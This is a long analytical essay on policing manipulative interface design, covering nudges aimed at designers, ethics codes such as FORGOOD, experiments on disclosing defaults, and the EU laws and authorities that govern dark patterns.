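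So enforcers respond to nudges, but only slightly, and in an experiment where punishing cost them nothing. Dimant and Gesche made punishment free to isolate the effect of the messages, and they say that costs may matter in the field. A manager who rejects a profitable screen will miss targets and possibly get a smaller bonus. This removes much of the advantage that Dimant and Shalvi claim for enforcers, because the manager profits from the bad design as much as the designer does. An app store reviewer with no stake in the app's sales would be a better candidate for nudging.

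Two other findings are more encouraging. Dimant and Gesche found that the messages had the most effect on people's views of what is acceptable where norms were vague, and norms about countdown timers and grey buttons are vague. They also asked 225 people about an invented company in which someone had accepted a bribe, and similar messages increased the intention to report it. Dimant and Shalvi consider it an open question whether meta-nudging works in the long term. Nobody seems to have tried it on design managers, though the experiment wouldn't be difficult to run.

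### Why a paid designer can ignore a nudge

The objection fails logically, but a related practical problem remains. A nudge is by definition easy to avoid, so a designer will resist one if her employer pays her to.

Suppose the consent platform switches on the "Reject all" button, and the news site's acceptance rate falls from 85 to 55 percent. The site has 200,000 visitors a month and earns two cents more from each one who accepts, so it loses $1,200 a month. The manager sees the drop on the dashboard and asks what happened, and the designer switches the button off again, so the nudge lasts only until someone notices its effect.

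The platform could make the button harder to remove, but only up to a point. If the designer had to call the platform and wait a week, that would be sludge. If she couldn't remove the button at all, that would be a restriction. Either might be a good idea, but neither would be a nudge, because any measure strong enough to stop a determined designer is too strong to count as one.

Users are in a weaker position than designers. Hansen and Jespersen argue that the freedom to ignore a nudge often exists only in principle, because designers use nudges exactly where people tend not to act on their considered preferences. A visitor looks at a cookie banner for a second or two. The designer has test results, working hours and a reason to care, so she really is free to ignore the nudge. The same button can therefore influence the visitor much more than the designer who put it there.

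This suggests using nudges for designers who are indifferent or rushed. A small shop that installs whatever comes with its website software will probably keep a fair default for years. Tahaei, Vaniea and Rashid (2022) argue in *Embedding Privacy Into Design Through Software Developers* that developers need usable tools as well as support from their organisations, educators and regulators. Tools won't be enough for a firm that knowingly profits from a bad design.

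For such a firm, the deliberateness that the objection relies on becomes an argument for oversight. Hansen and Jespersen make a related point about the defence that some influence is unavoidable. People all die eventually, they note, and that doesn't justify killing anyone. An accidental influence and an intended one may look the same on the screen, but somebody who intends the influence takes on responsibility for it. They can explain why they did it, and other people can judge the explanation. (Some laws also cover effects that nobody intended.)

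Someone who acts deliberately can also respond to reasons, rules and penalties. The news site's layout earns it $14,400 a year. If a regulator can fine the site $100,000 and has a one in five chance of catching it in a given year, the expected fine is $20,000 and the layout is no longer profitable. If the chance is one in twenty, the expected fine is $5,000 and the layout is still profitable. A nudge changes neither the layout's earnings nor the size of the fine, but it can make detection more likely. The platform could ask any designer who switches off "Reject all" to type a one-line reason, and keep the answer. This takes ten seconds, so the designer remains free to switch the option off. But it prompts her to think, and it leaves a dated record that an inspector could later use to judge whether the firm understood what it was doing.

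### Who nudges the nudger's nudger?

Another worry is that if designers need someone to nudge them, the people who write the templates presumably do too, because they are also nudgers, and so on without end.

The regress follows only if every nudger needs another nudger above them, but a nudge is one of several kinds of check. A law on consent can govern the consent platform's template, a court can apply that law, and voters can replace the legislators who wrote it, all without nudging anyone. Similarly, appeal courts, published reasons and newspapers usually each help catch some of judges' mistakes, and these checks can be worth having even if none is perfect.

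Designers and the users they nudge can also act as checks on nudging. A design team that sets itself a fair template in January, before the quarterly targets arrive, is doing what Reijula and Hertwig call self-nudging. Users can report a bad banner to an authority with power over the platform whose template produced it.

The regress argument is at least right that each step up the chain concentrates power. The news site's designer affects visitors to one website, while the person who chooses the consent platform's default affects visitors to every site whose designer didn't take the time to change it. Most of those visitors have never heard of the platform. If a regulator has time to check only one of the two, it should check the platform.

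## Do codes of ethics restrain designers?

A code of ethics costs far less than a regulator and can influence a design before any user sees it. Researchers have written several for nudges, mostly as questions for designers to ask about their own work. Such a code restrains designers only if they answer honestly and have the power to act on their answers.

### What the codes ask

Lades and Delaney (2022), in *Nudge FORGOOD*, condense the philosophical debate about nudging into seven headings, whose initials spell the framework's name:

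- Fairness: does the nudge help some people at the expense of others? Making everyone take an active decision about money, for instance, may help people with time to think and hurt people who are struggling to make ends meet.
- Openness: can the public scrutinise the nudge, and could a watchful person notice its influence?
- Respect: does it respect people's autonomy, dignity, freedom of choice and privacy? Pictures of obese people on unhealthy food would fail on dignity.
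- Goals: does it serve good and legitimate ends? Profit at the expense of the people nudged does not qualify.
- Opinions: do people accept both the aim and the method?
- Options: would a different policy work better? A green nudge can do harm if it weakens support for a carbon tax.
- Delegation: did the nudgers get their power legitimately, do they have conflicts of interest, and are they competent?

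Lades and Delaney wrote the list mainly for government policymakers, though they think businesses could use it too. Using it is voluntary. They suggest using it throughout a project, particularly in a "pre-mortem", a meeting before work starts where the team imagines what could go wrong. They kept the list short so that people would remember it, whereas an OECD toolkit for the same purpose has 45 guidelines.

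Meske and Amojo's checklist for designers of digital nudges has four steps. First, the designer identifies the users and what they would prefer. Second, she sets a goal that benefits them. Third, she designs the nudge. Avoiding it must not burden users, and it must not involve incentives or coercion. If it works on automatic thinking and users can't see how, she also has to justify hiding this, and either tell them about the nudge or get their consent. Meske and Amojo consider a hidden nudge on deliberate thinking manipulative, so she has to reconsider it. Fourth, she checks whether the nudge worked and whether it harmed anyone.

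Nallur and colleagues are concerned with software that chooses its own nudges, and they address everyone who designs, tests or deploys it. These people should be able to show that a nudge has a measurable benefit for the person nudged, that people can refuse it without penalty, that its results are fair, and that users can see it. The questions come in three rounds, which Nallur and colleagues illustrate with an invented electronic wallet that recommends investments:

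1. When planning the wallet, the team lists the people it affects, including the user's dependants, and each point at which it nudges, with the bias that the nudge exploits.
2. During design, the team works out how users will give and withdraw consent, and how it will monitor the wallet for unexpected results.
3. At deployment, the team asks how quickly a user's complaint will reach the people who can fix the problem.

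Nallur, Renaud and Gudkov belong to a working group of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. The group is writing a standard for ethical nudging. The questions are their own, not the group's.

### How two honest reviewers could disagree

Suppose the streaming service asks two employees, Ruth and Daniel, to review its six cancellation screens using FORGOOD. They agree on several headings. On fairness, the screens are hardest on people who are short of time. On openness, subscribers can see every screen but can't see that the firm tests how many screens they will put up with. On options, a single page could hold the discount, the pause and the cancel button.

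Ruth and Daniel disagree about goals and respect. Ruth reviews the sixth screen, since that is the change the firm wants to make. She asks the analyst to survey the 300 extra subscribers the screen retained. Because 200 say they are glad they stayed and 100 say they gave up trying to cancel, she concludes that the screen does more good than harm. Daniel reviews all six screens together, because that is what a subscriber goes through. He thinks the firm has no right to take $10 a month from 100 people who were trying to leave, however pleased the other 200 are.

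Neither of them has misread FORGOOD. Lades and Delaney designed it to assess one nudge at a time and say it doesn't cover how several nudges interact, so Ruth can reasonably look at one screen. A firm could get all six of its screens through review one at a time. The framework also doesn't produce a verdict, and Lades and Delaney advise against turning the answers into a score.

Ruth and Daniel disagree partly about ethics itself, since Ruth is counting consequences and Daniel is thinking about what the firm owes each subscriber. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) concludes that dark patterns are ethically problematic but not always wrong, and recommends judging each case under all three main branches of normative ethics, usually taken to be consequences, duties and character. Following this advice would make Ruth and Daniel consider each other's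 reasons, but it wouldn't tell them how to decide when those reasons conflict.

The other two codes are stricter. Meske and Amojo require that people be able to avoid a nudge without effort, so six screens clearly break their rule. Nallur and colleagues rule out making people spend extra effort on the option the nudger dislikes. But taken literally, both rules would also prohibit a single page asking "Are you sure you want to delete your account?", which protects people from mistakes. Somebody still has to judge how much effort is too much.

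The review did some good even without a verdict, because it gave people at the firm their first reason to ask those 300 subscribers why they stayed.

### What happened when developers read a code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and updated it in 2018. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether reading the code affects decisions. The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each imagined joining a company as lead developer and decided what to do in 11 situations, most based on questions developers had posted online. About half read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code and saw a short version of it, with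 a link to the full text. The others read only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards.

The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's cars detected official tests and polluted less during them. In that situation, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics chose to write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who didn't see it.

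This evidence against codes is weaker than it looks. Both groups had read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics at all. With about 50 professionals in each group, it would usually have missed a difference of ten percentage points. McNamara and colleagues also cite several studies in other fields in which people with a code made fewer unethical decisions, and others that found no effect. Still, if reading a code had a large effect on software developers, it would probably have appeared in at least one of the 11 situations.

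Knowing about a real case may work better. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had chosen to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow such news may be more careful anyway, so this doesn't prove that the story changed anyone's mind. But it would be easy to test whether designers become less willing to build a screen after reading about a firm that had to refund its customers for using the same one.

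### Designers under commercial pressure

One claimed benefit of codes is that they give employees a reason to refuse an order. McNamara and colleagues' experiment didn't test this, because participants made imaginary decisions and had no manager's orders to refuse. At Volkswagen, engineers raised objections to the software with management but didn't take their concerns to the authorities. They already knew something was wrong, so a code telling them that would have added little.

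Developers report this kind of pressure themselves. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), they said whether their priorities in software projects helped or interfered with ethical considerations. Of the 22 who put release deadlines first, 14 reported interference, as did 14 of the 25 who put investors' expectations first. Both groups reported significantly more interference than developers who put quality first. The groups are small, and the answers describe developers' impressions rather than the software they built.

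Designers can face pressure even when no one gives them an order. *Privacy Starts with UI* (2026) notes that designers who have to increase engagement or data collection may come to treat deceptive designs as normal because they see and reuse them so often. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) describes research on how people talk themselves into unethical decisions by using euphemisms and taking small steps that each seem too minor to matter. The streaming service, for example, calls its goal "retention", and it added the sixth screen to a process that already had five.

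Codes are also harder to apply when developers are far removed from the effects of their work. In interviews by Widder and Nafus, discussed in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, software engineers saw the ethical effects of their work as too many steps away from them. Only about a third of the developers in *Who Speaks for Ethics?* said it was always clear how their code affected users. A question such as "Does this respect people's autonomy?" is hard to answer for someone who builds one component and never sees the finished page.

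Codes may therefore help most where a designer already has doubts and a manager is willing to listen. How she words her objection also matters. *We Wanted to Do Better Than the Law* (2026) discusses research finding that companies mostly treat privacy as a business risk rather than a benefit to users. A designer in such a company will probably get further by warning that a screen could lead to a fine than by arguing that it fails to respect users' dignity.

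### Letting employees demand reasons

None of these codes gives anyone outside the design team the power to demand an answer from the designers. A proposal for nudges at work would give that power to the nudged employees. It draws on the philosopher Rainer Forst's argument that people have a "right to justification", meaning that nobody should be subject to rules or structures that others can't justify to them.

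Before introducing a digital nudge, an employer would have to give its staff reasons for it, preferably in writing. In these reasons, the employer couldn't claim rights for itself that it denies to its staff, and the reasons would have to be ones that everyone affected could share. Employees who weren't convinced could demand a discussion before or after the nudge went live, for instance in a works council, where elected staff representatives meet management. The discussion might lead to changing or dropping the nudge.

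A ride-hailing app might show a driver who is logging off a message that two more rides would match last week's earnings. The company would have to explain why the message appears just when the driver has decided to stop. If the reason is that drivers are easiest to sway at that moment, drivers could ask for an earnings target that they switch on themselves.

Changing jobs is expensive, and applicants rarely know how a company's software will steer them. Both problems weaken the simpler answer suggested by Sugden's defence of markets, that people who dislike how an employer nudges them can work elsewhere. Telling employees about the nudge wouldn't be enough either, since a driver can understand the message and still have no say over it.

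No company has time to hold a meeting about every button, so under the proposal a discussion takes place only when employees ask for one. This gives the employer a reason to explain itself properly the first time. A more serious problem is that the employer may listen and change nothing. The right to a discussion would probably need legal backing, such as the laws in some countries that give works councils a share in decisions.

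Designers are employees too, so the streaming service's designer could challenge a nudge aimed at her by asking why her dashboard shows how many subscribers stay but not how many come back to cancel the following week. The sixth screen, however, mainly affects subscribers, who have no seat on the works council. If the right also covered nudges that employees have to build for others, she could demand a reason for that screen as well.

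### When a voluntary code becomes a legal standard

Critics of voluntary codes usually object that they bind only firms that choose to follow them. A firm that makes money by putting customers through six screens to cancel can decline to adopt FORGOOD, or adopt it and rate itself favorably.

Courts and authorities can use a code of ethics against firms that never signed it. The European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits practices that fall short of "professional diligence" and distort consumers' decisions. It defines diligence as the skill and care that people can reasonably expect of a trader, in line with honest market practice or good faith in the trader's field. An authority judging a cancellation page has to work out what that standard requires, and a code that respected designers follow would be good evidence. Meske and Amojo hope their guidelines will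 provide a standard for holding designers accountable.

The directive also covers companies that do sign a code. If a company advertises that it follows a code and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it, the company may be misleading consumers. As a side effect, a cautious company may prefer a vague code or none at all.

In *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation*, Yi and Li (2024) reviewed 65 studies from law and human-computer interaction, and they consider practical design guidelines one promising way to improve regulation. They also identify three obstacles. It is hard to say which dark patterns are actually wrong and to show a harm that the law can act on, and the term "dark pattern" keeps expanding to cover more kinds of design. A specific enough code can help settle which designs are wrong, but it can't show that a particular customer lost money.

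FORGOOD isn't specific enough to settle a case, and Lades and Delaney don't intend it as a mandatory checklist. A court that asked Ruth and Daniel for expert evidence would hear two different opinions. The court could still ask whether the firm had carried out any review, and what it did when the survey found 100 people who had given up. If the firm had no answer, it would have trouble claiming that it took care.

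A more precise standard would describe what a normal design looks like. In *Beyond Dark Patterns*, Caragay, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue that designers struggle to apply ethical guidelines to borderline cases and need to know what to build as well as what to avoid. They propose catalogues of how common functions, such as a shopping cart, usually behave. They call a design "dark" if it departs from what users expect and benefits the provider at users' expense. One example would be an unsubscribe function that users can't find. They compare these catalogues to industry standards for payment security and web accessibility. Catalogues would also be fairer to firms, which could check a design against them before launch.

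The weakness is that expectations follow common practice. Caragay and colleagues accept shops pushing overpriced extended warranties, partly because customers expect it. If every streaming service used six cancellation screens, subscribers would come to expect them, and the catalogue might list them as normal.

### Who writes the code

The same problem gets worse if the industry writes the standard itself. Gillard and Ho, in *Businesses FORGOOD*, adapt the seven headings for companies and acknowledge that profit can create a conflict of interest. They offer a baseline and a more demanding "gold standard", which differ most on three headings:

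| Heading | Baseline | Gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | Does the nudge respect autonomy, dignity, freedom of choice and privacy, given the person's relationship with the company? | No dark patterns or sludge, and opting out is easy |
| Goals | Does it aim to improve outcomes for the people targeted, the beneficiaries "and/or" other stakeholders? | It clearly benefits the people targeted |
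| Delegation | Does the company have the regulatory right and the ability to do it? | Is it ethical as well as legal? |

The six cancellation screens could pass the baseline on goals because they make money for shareholders, who are stakeholders, but the screens would fail the gold standard. Only the gold standard explicitly bans dark patterns and sludge, and companies are free to ignore it.

The baseline question on delegation creates a further problem for anyone hoping to use such a code in court, because it amounts to asking whether the nudge is legal. If courts use the code to determine what diligent firms do, and firms applying the code have to check the law to see what they may do, neither the code nor the law sets a limit.

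Gillard and Ho suggest that industry bodies could base professional standards on their proposal, and that companies may find self-regulation more efficient than complying with a patchwork of laws. They leave adoption and oversight for later. In their example of an invented savings app, the company records that the app would pass the "front page test" of public opinion but gives no evidence. This is only an illustration, but a busy firm could easily fill in the whole form the same way. The *Wider World Behavioural Science Ethics Initiative* at the London School of Economics has seed funding to develop the company version further.

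One reason to involve the industry is that its designers know which rules are workable. Another is that a professional body has more reason to be strict than any single firm, because one company's scandal can discredit everyone in the field. Courts can also reject a low standard even if it is common. In 1932 a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few owners supplied radios at the time.

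But a court case comes years after the design, so it matters who writes the code of ethics. Lades and Delaney describe a proposal by Fabbri and Faure in which citizens would draw up the principles for nudging, policymakers would then agree to them, and an independent agency would apply them. The proposal was meant for government nudges, but the argument for outside authors is at least as strong for companies, which lose money when the code is strict.

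## Does disclosing a nudge protect the user?

Disclosure rules appeal to lawmakers because they don't limit what firms can design or what customers can choose. Some codes of ethics, such as Meske and Amojo's checklist, rely on disclosure too. Supporters hope that people who know about a nudge can resist it. In most experiments so far, though, telling people about a default has done little to stop them following it.

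### Four things a firm could disclose

"Transparency" covers several practices that achieve different things. The streaming service with six cancellation screens could do any of these:

- **Tell subscribers that a nudge is present**, for instance with a line at the top of the page warning that its layout may affect their decision. This might put them on their guard, but they wouldn't know against what.
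- **Tell subscribers its purpose**, which is to keep them from leaving. They could then judge whether the firm wants the same thing as they do.
- **Publish the policy behind it**, including the retention target. Few subscribers would read this, but journalists and consumer groups could, and the firm would have to defend the policy in public.
- **Give its records to an authority or to researchers.** The test results would show why the firm added the sixth screen.

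Notices on the screen are meant to help the person who is choosing. Published policies and records help other people hold the firm to account, so they can work even if every subscriber ignores them. (For governments, publication is also a condition of democratic control.)

A notice beside every nudge would be unworkable because any page contains so many. Ivanković and Engelen call such a requirement too demanding in *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness* (2019). They build on a weaker standard from the philosopher Luc Bovens, that a watchful person must be able to spot the nudge and work out its aim. Bovens also suggested that nudges "typically work best in the dark". If he was right, disclosure would protect people by weakening nudges, and researchers have tested this many times.

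### What happened when researchers disclosed defaults

One early test used an imaginary advance directive, a form on which people state what medical care they would want if they became too ill to speak for themselves. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, in *Warning* (2015), recruited more than 750 Carnegie Mellon graduates and *New York Times* readers. Participants could accept each of five treatments, such as dialysis or a feeding tube, decline it in favour of comfort, or leave the decision to someone else. Some forms had the life-prolonging answers already ticked, and others had the comfort answers ticked.

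Before starting, some participants read that the study was about defaults and that these varied between participants. The rest learned this only after finishing. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked in advance. The table shows how often people chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

| | Comfort ticked in advance | Life-prolonging treatment ticked in advance | Gap |
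|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| First form, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Second form, for people told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the warning weakened the default, but emphasise that the default still worked. The gap between the two default groups shrank by about two fifths, which would be useful protection if it held up elsewhere. Among people who had been warned, the default had a statistically significant effect on only one individual treatment, dialysis. The warning was also unusually frank. It revealed that other people had the opposite default, so nobody could take the ticked answer as a recommendation, and few firms would volunteer anything similar.

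In *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016), Steffel, Williams and Pogacar told some participants how a default was meant to influence them. In one of their seven experiments, they offered 210 people on a university campus free hot chocolate. Everyone had whipped cream when it was the default, and 6 percent did when they had to ask for it. When a second sign disclosed the default and its intent, the figures were 90 percent and 2 percent. Across four of the other experiments, the average effect of the default was 1.29 standard deviations with disclosure and 1.16 without, which is not a reliable difference. Both effects are roughly three times the average that Mertens and colleagues found for nudges in general.

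Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018), in *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, gave people €10 to keep or donate to a fund that buys up carbon emission permits. A control group typed in any amount. The others saw a default donation of €8, with one button to accept it and another to choose a different amount. Some of them also read that the default might influence their decision, that its purpose was to encourage higher donations, or both. The default raised donations, and none of the three messages significantly changed its effect.

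In an earlier version by Bruns and colleagues, with 214 students in Rotterdam, the default raised donations even though most students who saw it chose a different amount. About 12 percent of all the students gave exactly €8, and the average donation was €2.63. The default may have worked by getting a few more people to give the full €8, by drawing other donations up towards it, or both.

Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications in a meta-analysis, *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, and found that disclosure even made nudges more effective on average, by a medium-sized amount. This average calls for caution because disclosure had no significant effect in the few studies that included a group with no nudge. Defaults also account for 88 percent of the results, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory.

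*Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews much of the same research and gives several reasons why these studies may understate what disclosure can do. One is that many participants never took the disclosure in. In several studies, only about half or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about it. In two experiments by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, about a third of participants noticed a preselected option without help, and almost 60 percent noticed it when a message pointed it out.

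Participants also had reasons to go along with the nudge. The most common task was answering extra survey questions for no pay, as a favour to the researchers, who often decided whether participants got paid for the main survey. People may well read a disclosure from those researchers as a polite instruction. Customers of a streaming service have no such reason to do the company a favour. Michaelsen found one study of defaults with real stakes in which disclosure did reduce compliance. The share of people giving part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62 to 50 percent.

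Disclosing a default usually leaves it about as strong as before, at least when little is at stake. Nobody has shown that this holds for a hidden charge or a cancellation process that takes six screens, where the firm gains directly from the customer's loss.

### Why a disclosed nudge can still work

Ivanković and Engelen offer two explanations for a nudge that still works after it is disclosed. People may share the nudger's goal, in which case they don't need protecting. Or the nudge may be hard to resist even for someone who knows about it, which is a reason to worry.

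One of Steffel and colleagues' experiments helps to separate the two. They asked 817 people to imagine choosing energy-saving features for a rented apartment. The landlord said either that he wanted to help the environment or that he wanted a tax break. People ended up with an average of 11.2 of the 14 features when the apartment included them by default, compared with 5.5 when they had to add them. The gap was about as large when the landlord explained the default beforehand as when he explained it afterwards, even when he wanted the tax break, so agreement with his goal can't explain the result.

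People did take the disclosure into account. In a similar experiment with luxury features, those who learned what the landlord wanted chose fewer features, 4.9 instead of 6.1. But they chose fewer whether or not the features were included by default, so the default had as strong an effect as before. They had become more wary of the landlord but hadn't corrected for how he had arranged the choice.

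Steffel and colleagues think this is because a default affects which reasons people think of first. Someone who already has the upgraded oven first thinks of reasons to keep it, and these carry more weight than the reasons against it that come to mind later. Knowing about the default doesn't change this order. Extra time doesn't either, since making people wait at least a minute before choosing had no effect. Asking them to write down, before they chose, why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each feature did help, cutting the default's effect from 4.4 features to 2.4. Regulators might therefore protect people better by banning the preselected option and making customers choose than by requiring a notice about it.

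Disclosure can still be worth having because it respects customers' right to know what someone is doing to them, and gives them grounds to complain or buy elsewhere. Customers seem to appreciate it. People who were told about the default in advance thought the landlord was more ethical, and were more willing to deal with him again, than people who found out afterwards. This was true even when he wanted the tax break.

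A firm that discloses a profitable default may keep the profit, gain goodwill, and be able to tell a regulator that its customers knew what they were agreeing to. Disclosure does not ensure that the default is the best one for the customer. When Carnegie Mellon University announced Loewenstein's result, his co-author David Hagmann said that policymakers could use such nudges without ethical concerns, but only if the default was actually the best one for the person.

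### Can people resist a nudge they don't know about?

Many ethicists want disclosure because they doubt that people can easily resist an influence they can't detect. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, set out the reasoning like this:

1. A nudge is permissible only if it is easy to resist.
2. A nudge is easy to resist only if the person can easily become aware of it.
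3. A person can easily become aware of a nudge only if it is transparent.
4. A nudge is therefore permissible only if it is transparent.

They reject step 2. In their example, a chief executive wants his staff to buy expensive, unhealthy snacks and secretly has the cafeteria put them at eye level. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years, looks for something healthier and takes it. He doesn't know that anyone arranged the food to influence him, yet he easily resists the nudge.

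A critic might reply that Jacob had nothing to resist, since the snacks never tempted him. De Marco and Douglas therefore add Liliana, who is on a diet and does feel tempted. She reminds herself why she started the diet and walks on, still knowing nothing about the nudge. A critic might also reply that resisting a nudge means *intending* to defy it, which requires knowing about it. By that definition, a nudge with a tiny effect, which people overrode whenever they wanted something else, would count as hard to resist just because they hadn't noticed it, and it's difficult to see why being hard to resist in this sense should make a nudge wrong.

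They also apply their view to a default. Joe fills in a driving licence form that will register him as an organ donor unless he ticks a box. He thinks for a few seconds and ticks it. On their account, he has resisted the nudge because he intentionally did something other than what it was meant to get him to do.

The argument works for Joe, but it works less well for everyone who might meet such a box. Suppose an airline's checkout page has a preselected box that adds $20 of travel insurance, and three passengers reach it:

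- Ana never buys travel insurance. She sees the tick and removes it, without wondering why it was there.
- Ben doesn't see the box and pays the $20.
- Carla sees the box but doesn't know whether she needs insurance. She leaves it ticked because she assumes that the airline recommends it.

Ana is like Joe. She needed to know that the box was ticked, but not that ticked boxes influence people or that the airline was counting on this. De Marco and Douglas distinguish these as facts about the setting, its effect and the nudger. Ben didn't know the fact about the setting, so he never had a chance to decide otherwise. A large line reading "Insurance: $20. Remove" would help him much more than a paragraph about the airline's motives.

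Carla has the same information as Ana but no settled preference to act on. She might benefit from learning that the airline earns a commission on each policy, but disclosure could also make things worse for her. De Marco and Douglas describe an employer that enrols its staff in a pension by default and tells them this is to increase their savings. Staff may take this as good advice and find it harder to opt out. If the airline wrote that it includes insurance "to protect our customers", Carla would probably be even less likely to untick the box.

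The advance directives show the same difference between settled and unsettled preferences. When Loewenstein and colleagues asked about the overall goal of care, more than 75 percent of people in every group chose comfort, whichever answer was pre-ticked. The researchers suggest that these highly educated participants had firm views on the general question. The default changed answers only on specific treatments, which most people have presumably thought about less.

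So De Marco and Douglas are right that a person can resist a nudge without knowing about it. They limit this claim to individual nudges aimed at individual people, and accept that there may be other reasons for transparency. A regulator has to consider all passengers, including those who overlook the box or have no firm view about insurance.

### Notices chosen for each user

If different people need different information, software could give each of them a different notice. In *Personalized transparency in digital nudging* (2023), the philosopher Stefano Calboli proposes this for government websites and considers two versions. In one, the software shows a notice only to people who tend to decide by intuition, and spares those who would think carefully anyway. In the other, everyone gets a notice, either in words or as a picture, depending on which they understand better.

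Calboli supports the version that changes only the format of notices, and rejects the one that removes them if it makes anyone less likely to deliberate or to scrutinise the government's actions. This distinction seems right. There is also a good case for more specific notices. A visitor who read a sign at the canteen door saying that the manager had changed the layout to encourage healthy eating still wouldn't know that the nudge was the position of the salad.

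Personalising notices, however, requires data on how each person thinks, the same kind of data that makes hypernudges possible. It's also hard to tell whether a notice has worked. As Calboli says, someone can pick the French fries on impulse or after careful thought, and the choice looks the same. Calboli suggests that neuroscience might help, but websites won't have brain scans of their visitors.

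More basically, a disclosure is itself choice architecture. Somebody decides its wording, size and timing, each of which can influence the user's choice. Michaelsen calls a nudge combined with its disclosure a "double nudge" and cites an experiment in which the disclosure message had a larger effect than the default it disclosed, although the difference may have been due to chance.

Suppose the law required the streaming service to state the purpose of its six screens. The firm could test two sentences on 10,000 departing subscribers each:

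- "We added these steps to keep you subscribed." With this sentence, 2,300 people stay.
- "We added these steps so that nobody loses their saved series by accident." With this one, 2,450 stay.

The firm will use the second sentence, and may be able to find an employee who believes it. It could also use personalisation to find the most profitable sentence for each subscriber. An inspector who tried to cancel would see only one of these sentences.

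A regulator could prevent this by writing the sentence itself, as governments do with health warnings on cigarettes, but a fixed text will suit some services badly. Alternatively, the regulator could let firms write their own notices and judge the notices by what users understand. A firm would have to show that, say, 80 percent of a random sample of users could state what the default was and how to change it. That would also address the problem Michaelsen found, that people often miss disclosures altogether.

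### Explaining a feed and offering another one

Recommender systems are harder to disclose than a ticked box, because they make a new selection for each user each time. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria behind their recommendations and why some count for more than others. Small firms are exempt. If a platform offers several ways of ranking content, users must be able to switch between them from the part of the page where the recommendations appear.

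Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one option for each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour. A social network could comply by offering a feed of the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. None of these rules would apply to the invented streaming service, because it shows its own catalogue and not material from its users.

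The explanation alone probably protects very few people, since hardly anyone reads terms and conditions. The option without profiling is more useful because users who dislike their feed can switch to it. Even if users read nothing, the Act lets authorities and approved researchers get information from the largest platforms, including explanations of how they test their recommender systems.

It's difficult to say how many people choose the feed without profiling, because the regular content moderation reports that the Act requires from platforms don't have to state how many users switch feeds. The Act also doesn't say which feed must be the default. If a platform starts everyone on the profiled feed, the experiments on disclosed defaults give good reason to expect most people to stay there, even if they know about the alternative.

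A low figure wouldn't prove that people prefer profiling, either. Suppose 3 percent of a network's users have switched to the newest-first feed through a menu. The network then asks a random group of new users to pick a feed, with neither option preselected, and 30 percent pick newest-first. Most people who would choose that feed when asked evidently don't look for it in a menu. Some of the 30 percent might find the feed dull and switch to the other one within a week, so the network should count again after a month. An authority could ask for both numbers.

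## Who polices interface design in the European Union?

The European Union has no single regulator for interface design. Responsibility may fall to a consumer authority, a data protection authority, a national platform regulator or the European Commission (the EU's executive), depending on what the design does and who runs the site. Some designs fall under several of these authorities, and others fit none of their laws well. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would fill many of the gaps, but firms don't have to follow it unless it becomes law.

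### Four laws and their enforcers

| Law | Who enforces it | Whom it covers | What it means for design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | National consumer authorities | Any business that deals with consumers | No misleading or aggressive practices |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | National data protection authorities | Anyone who processes personal data | Consent must be free and informed, and processing fair |
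| Digital Services Act (DSA) | National coordinators, and the Commission for the largest platforms | Online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces | No interfaces that deceive or manipulate users (Article 25) |
| Digital Markets Act (DMA) | The Commission | "Gatekeepers", the firms that control the most important platforms | No designs that defeat the Act's other rules (Article 13(4)) |

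The consumer directive has the widest scope. The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes it as a general safety net. The directive covers any trader who targets consumers in the EU, including traders based elsewhere, and applies before, during and after a sale. As a directive, it works through 27 national laws. It dates from 2005, before subscription apps and personalised feeds. Authorities also have to prove a lot. Unless a practice is on a fixed blacklist of those that are always unfair, an authority has to show that it is likely to change what an average consumer decides.

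Data protection authorities can act only where a design affects personal data, but that includes consent banners and most privacy settings. Their joint board published guidelines on dark patterns in social media in 2022. Beltrán's *Neutralising Deceptive Patterns* explains that the guidelines sort these patterns into six groups, such as "overloading" and "hindering". The Spanish authority, where Beltrán works, goes further. It argues that addictive designs can disturb sleep and cause anxiety, so firms must formally assess these risks, and that such designs would rarely pass a proportionality test. This is one authority's guidance, and courts may disagree with it.

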